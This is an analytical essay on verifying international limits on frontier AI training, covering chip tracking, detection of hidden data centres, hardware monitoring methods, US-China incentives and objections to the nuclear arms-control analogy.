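Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power, give off a lot of heat and come from a handful of factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips could therefore serve the same purpose as uranium did in the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

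Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split enforcement into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden data centres is the weak point. They think the other two tasks are technically possible today, because as a last resort inspectors can cut a building's power and governments can halt chip production.

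Larger data centres are easier to find. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

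How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposals usually limit the total number of calculations in one training run. An H100 can do about 10^15 of them per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. The time a hidden site would need to reach a limit of 10^25 is then

time = limit ÷ (chips × speed × efficiency) = 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

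The four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey that set a strict limit put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27.

| Limit on one training run | Time with 10,000 hidden chips | Time with 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 calculations | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10^27 calculations | 8 years | 79 years |

An agreement with the highest limit could tolerate a lot of hidden hardware, but under the lowest limit, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the rules in a month. The limit would also have to come down over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Seismologists had a similar problem detecting small underground nuclear tests, but the tremor from a given explosion wasn't getting smaller every year.

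If a government deliberately hid its chips, they would be even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. These figures are estimates from public information, and the 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

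### What inspectors could check inside a data centre

Someone can find a data centre without learning what its owner is doing there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring or controlling AI by how close they are to use. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are usable now. The methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chips, exist only as designs. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the counters, and chips containing them would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

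| What an inspector wants to know | Method | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large undeclared data centre? | Satellites, power records | Mostly works above 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding it |
| Is there a small one? | Informants, sales records | Unreliable |
| Have chips left a declared site? | Jointly monitored gates and cameras | Feasible in under two years |
| Is the site training a model or running one for customers? | Power and network readings | About 95 percent accurate if the operator cooperates; untested against cheating |
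| How large was a training run? | Counters on chips, rerunning samples of the work | Not ready for use against a government |
| Is anyone inventing better algorithms? | Whistleblowers, interviews, reviews of code | Early ideas |

The estimate for monitoring gates comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which borrows the method from the START treaty on nuclear missiles. Under START, inspectors from the other country stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle big enough to hold a banned item. Because a chip, unlike a missile, fits in a rucksack, the AI version would depend much more on cameras inside the building.

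Restrictions on research would be harder to police than restrictions on hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering, but says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. The consultants of 1946 had similar worries about inspectors who would have to track where scientists were working.

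With today's verification tools, governments would have to rely on blunt measures. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not check well enough. IFP thinks a reliable agreement now would probably need mass inspections or shutdowns, and that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A more optimistic Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finds that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

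These views differ less than they seem to, because the serious effort has barely begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that reruns samples of the work done on a single rack of chips. It also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Amodo builds this sort of equipment, so it has an interest in saying the problem is solvable. Its pilot is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

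Better instruments might not settle the matter. Daley describes a vicious circle that begins when a government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid of spying. More powerful analysis can make this worse, because the readings that expose a forbidden training run may also show how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Stalin had a similar reason to refuse a survey of his uranium mines.

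Lawfare describes a promising cryptographic method in which one country runs agreed software on its secret data and proves to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. If this worked across a whole data centre, it would remove much of the reason for secrecy. But the security features on current AI chips do not yet cover work spread over many chips, according to Ansari, and frontier training uses thousands. Daley adds that no proof can settle how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept. The same question arose in the test ban talks.

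Until these tools exist, governments mostly depend on what companies tell them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by United Nations scientific advisers, warns that company reports do not replace outside checks. AI therefore does not yet meet this condition for limits on training. An incident channel needs much less verification because it restricts nobody.

Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and look for research both countries could trust. Their group includes Jeffrey Ding, who studied why nuclear safety technology was so hard to share.

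### A rival with its own reason to agree

Every agreement with Moscow in the table came when Soviet leaders had something to gain, and the 1946 plan failed when the Soviet leader wanted a bomb more than a deal. The Chinese exchange shows that the rival's interest is not enough, since China's scientists wanted to continue and American politics obstructed it. The condition is also somewhat circular, because any government that signs an agreement must have had some reason to. It is therefore useful only to someone who can recognise that reason beforehand.

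The reasons for the United States and China to cooperate on AI vary by issue. Both would suffer if an accident were mistaken for an attack. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

Daley points out that even exchanging warnings about large training runs, a smaller step than slowing down, appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expects to win has little reason to give such warnings, even if the country behind it would welcome them. IFP puts Chinese models about eight months behind the American frontier, so the United States may well be the more reluctant party, as it was in 1946 over giving up its bombs.

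When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too ("does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"). *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published in AI Frontiers, quotes the exchange and calls the problem an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both want an agreement but be unable to rely on each other to keep it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that trust is unnecessary if each country is confident that the other is also constrained. She is probably right, but that confidence would have to come from verification, which is not ready.

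American policy on chips makes a deal harder. IFP recommends both working with China on guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and tightening chip controls to preserve the American lead and gain time. The American government can pursue both aims, but to the Chinese government they may look as one-sided as Baruch's plan. Under an agreement based on counting chips, China would also have to declare any it had obtained despite American law.

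Wasil and colleagues note that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies attract members partly by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. For China, the obvious equivalent would be access to chips, which the United States is withholding.

### Objections to the analogy

Many critics think comparing AI with the bomb is a mistake. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn call the comparison "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. AI is useful in hospitals, offices and armies, and its military value comes in degrees, whereas a nuclear weapon has one use and a country either has one or does not. An agency that tried to keep AI from spreading would be controlling something more like electricity than plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn fear the comparison makes people expect far more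 control than governments can deliver.

One difference that Klyman and Piliero (2024) emphasise in *AI and the A-bomb* is that private companies build AI, whereas the American government owned the Manhattan Project. Truman could order the Atomic Energy Commission to build a hydrogen bomb or to stop. A president who wants to slow AI has to deal with shareholders, courts and customers, and the companies may know much more than the government does.

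AI is harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive, and much easier to copy because a trained model is a file. Once someone has stolen or published a model, counting chips no longer controls who has it, although running the largest models still takes a fair amount of hardware. Nobody has a dependable way to stop a copied model from working. After spies gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, Soviet scientists still needed four years to build one, but stealing a finished model would save a rival nearly all the work.

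Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and critics say this leaves governments without the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. The atomic scientists disagreed much more about politics than about physics. In 1942, some of them wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton later recalled thinking that if the risk was real, "these bombs must never be made", according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. Physicists could calculate whether this would happen and concluded that it would not, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligent AI.

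Finally, many of the people who warn about AI make money from it. A company that says its product could take over the internet is also saying how powerful the product is, and the rules it proposes might be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. IFP makes a milder version of this complaint, saying that the employees' letter of July 2026 gave no specific justification for its claims and that judging them properly takes more than open letters and companies' private studies.

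The objection about copying is the most serious, because it limits what any hardware-based system could achieve. The objection about money is weaker than it looks. Warnings from people who stand to gain from them are not new. Compton's 1942 warning about a German bomb also helped his request for a faster programme. The companies would also lose sales in a slowdown. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but not to assume the claims are false.

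### What a loose analogy is good for

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand how researchers use the analogy. Few of the 43 works in her review claim that governments could simply copy a nuclear institution. She finds three uses of the analogy that work even if the technologies are not very similar.

Theories of deterrence and arms races give people precise terms for describing how two rivals might behave, including where AI differs. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combine models of nuclear arms races and patent races, and find that investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner.

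Another use of the precedent is as a warning. The failure of Baruch's plan suggests what a rival will not accept, and the troubles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggest what an "IAEA for AI" could not do. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons does not suit AI. The last use is to widen the range of ideas people take seriously, as Zaidi and Dafoe do with the 1946 plan.

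This is a fair defence of reading the history as a source of ideas. But if similarities and differences both teach lessons, no fact about AI could count against the analogy, so the analogy gives no evidence that any particular idea will work. Someone who wants to build an inspection system, for example, still has to test the instruments.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style controls may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easily available. Training a frontier model fits the first description today, but the finished model could fit the second as soon as somebody leaks it. Horowitz and Kahn's objection and the case for counting chips can therefore both be right, about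 different stages of the same system.

Private ownership of AI may also help a little. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so diplomats can cite them in an agreement more easily than those of a secret weapons programme. In 1946 there were no published tests for plutonium bombs that a treaty could cite.

### Ten cases are not many

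Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. The ten cases cover fewer than ten of these combinations because several have the same pattern, so they cannot show which condition mattered most or whether two of them work only together. The cases are also not independent. Oppenheimer appears in four of them, and the failure of 1946 affected what people thought possible in 1949.

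People also chose these cases knowing how they turned out. Bohr and Pugwash are famous, while nobody has written much about scientists who approached a minister and heard nothing back. Hindsight affects the choice of conditions too. Because the scientists won, it is easy to say that members of Congress had not yet settled on their positions in October 1945. If the scientists had lost, historians might well have written that they arrived too late.

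The untried alternatives leave a bigger gap. Nobody tried Bohr's approach to Stalin, Fermi and Rabi's pledge, or the Acheson-Lilienthal plan without Baruch's changes. Some of these might have worked and others might have made things worse, but archival work can't settle which.

Hatz reports similar cautions from researchers who use this history. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear weapons are only one example of this kind of technology, and that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one. Her earliest works on AI control drew mainly on the 1940s, when a few physicists were trying to warn governments about a weapon that did not yet exist. Newer ones draw more often on the treaties and inspectors that came later.
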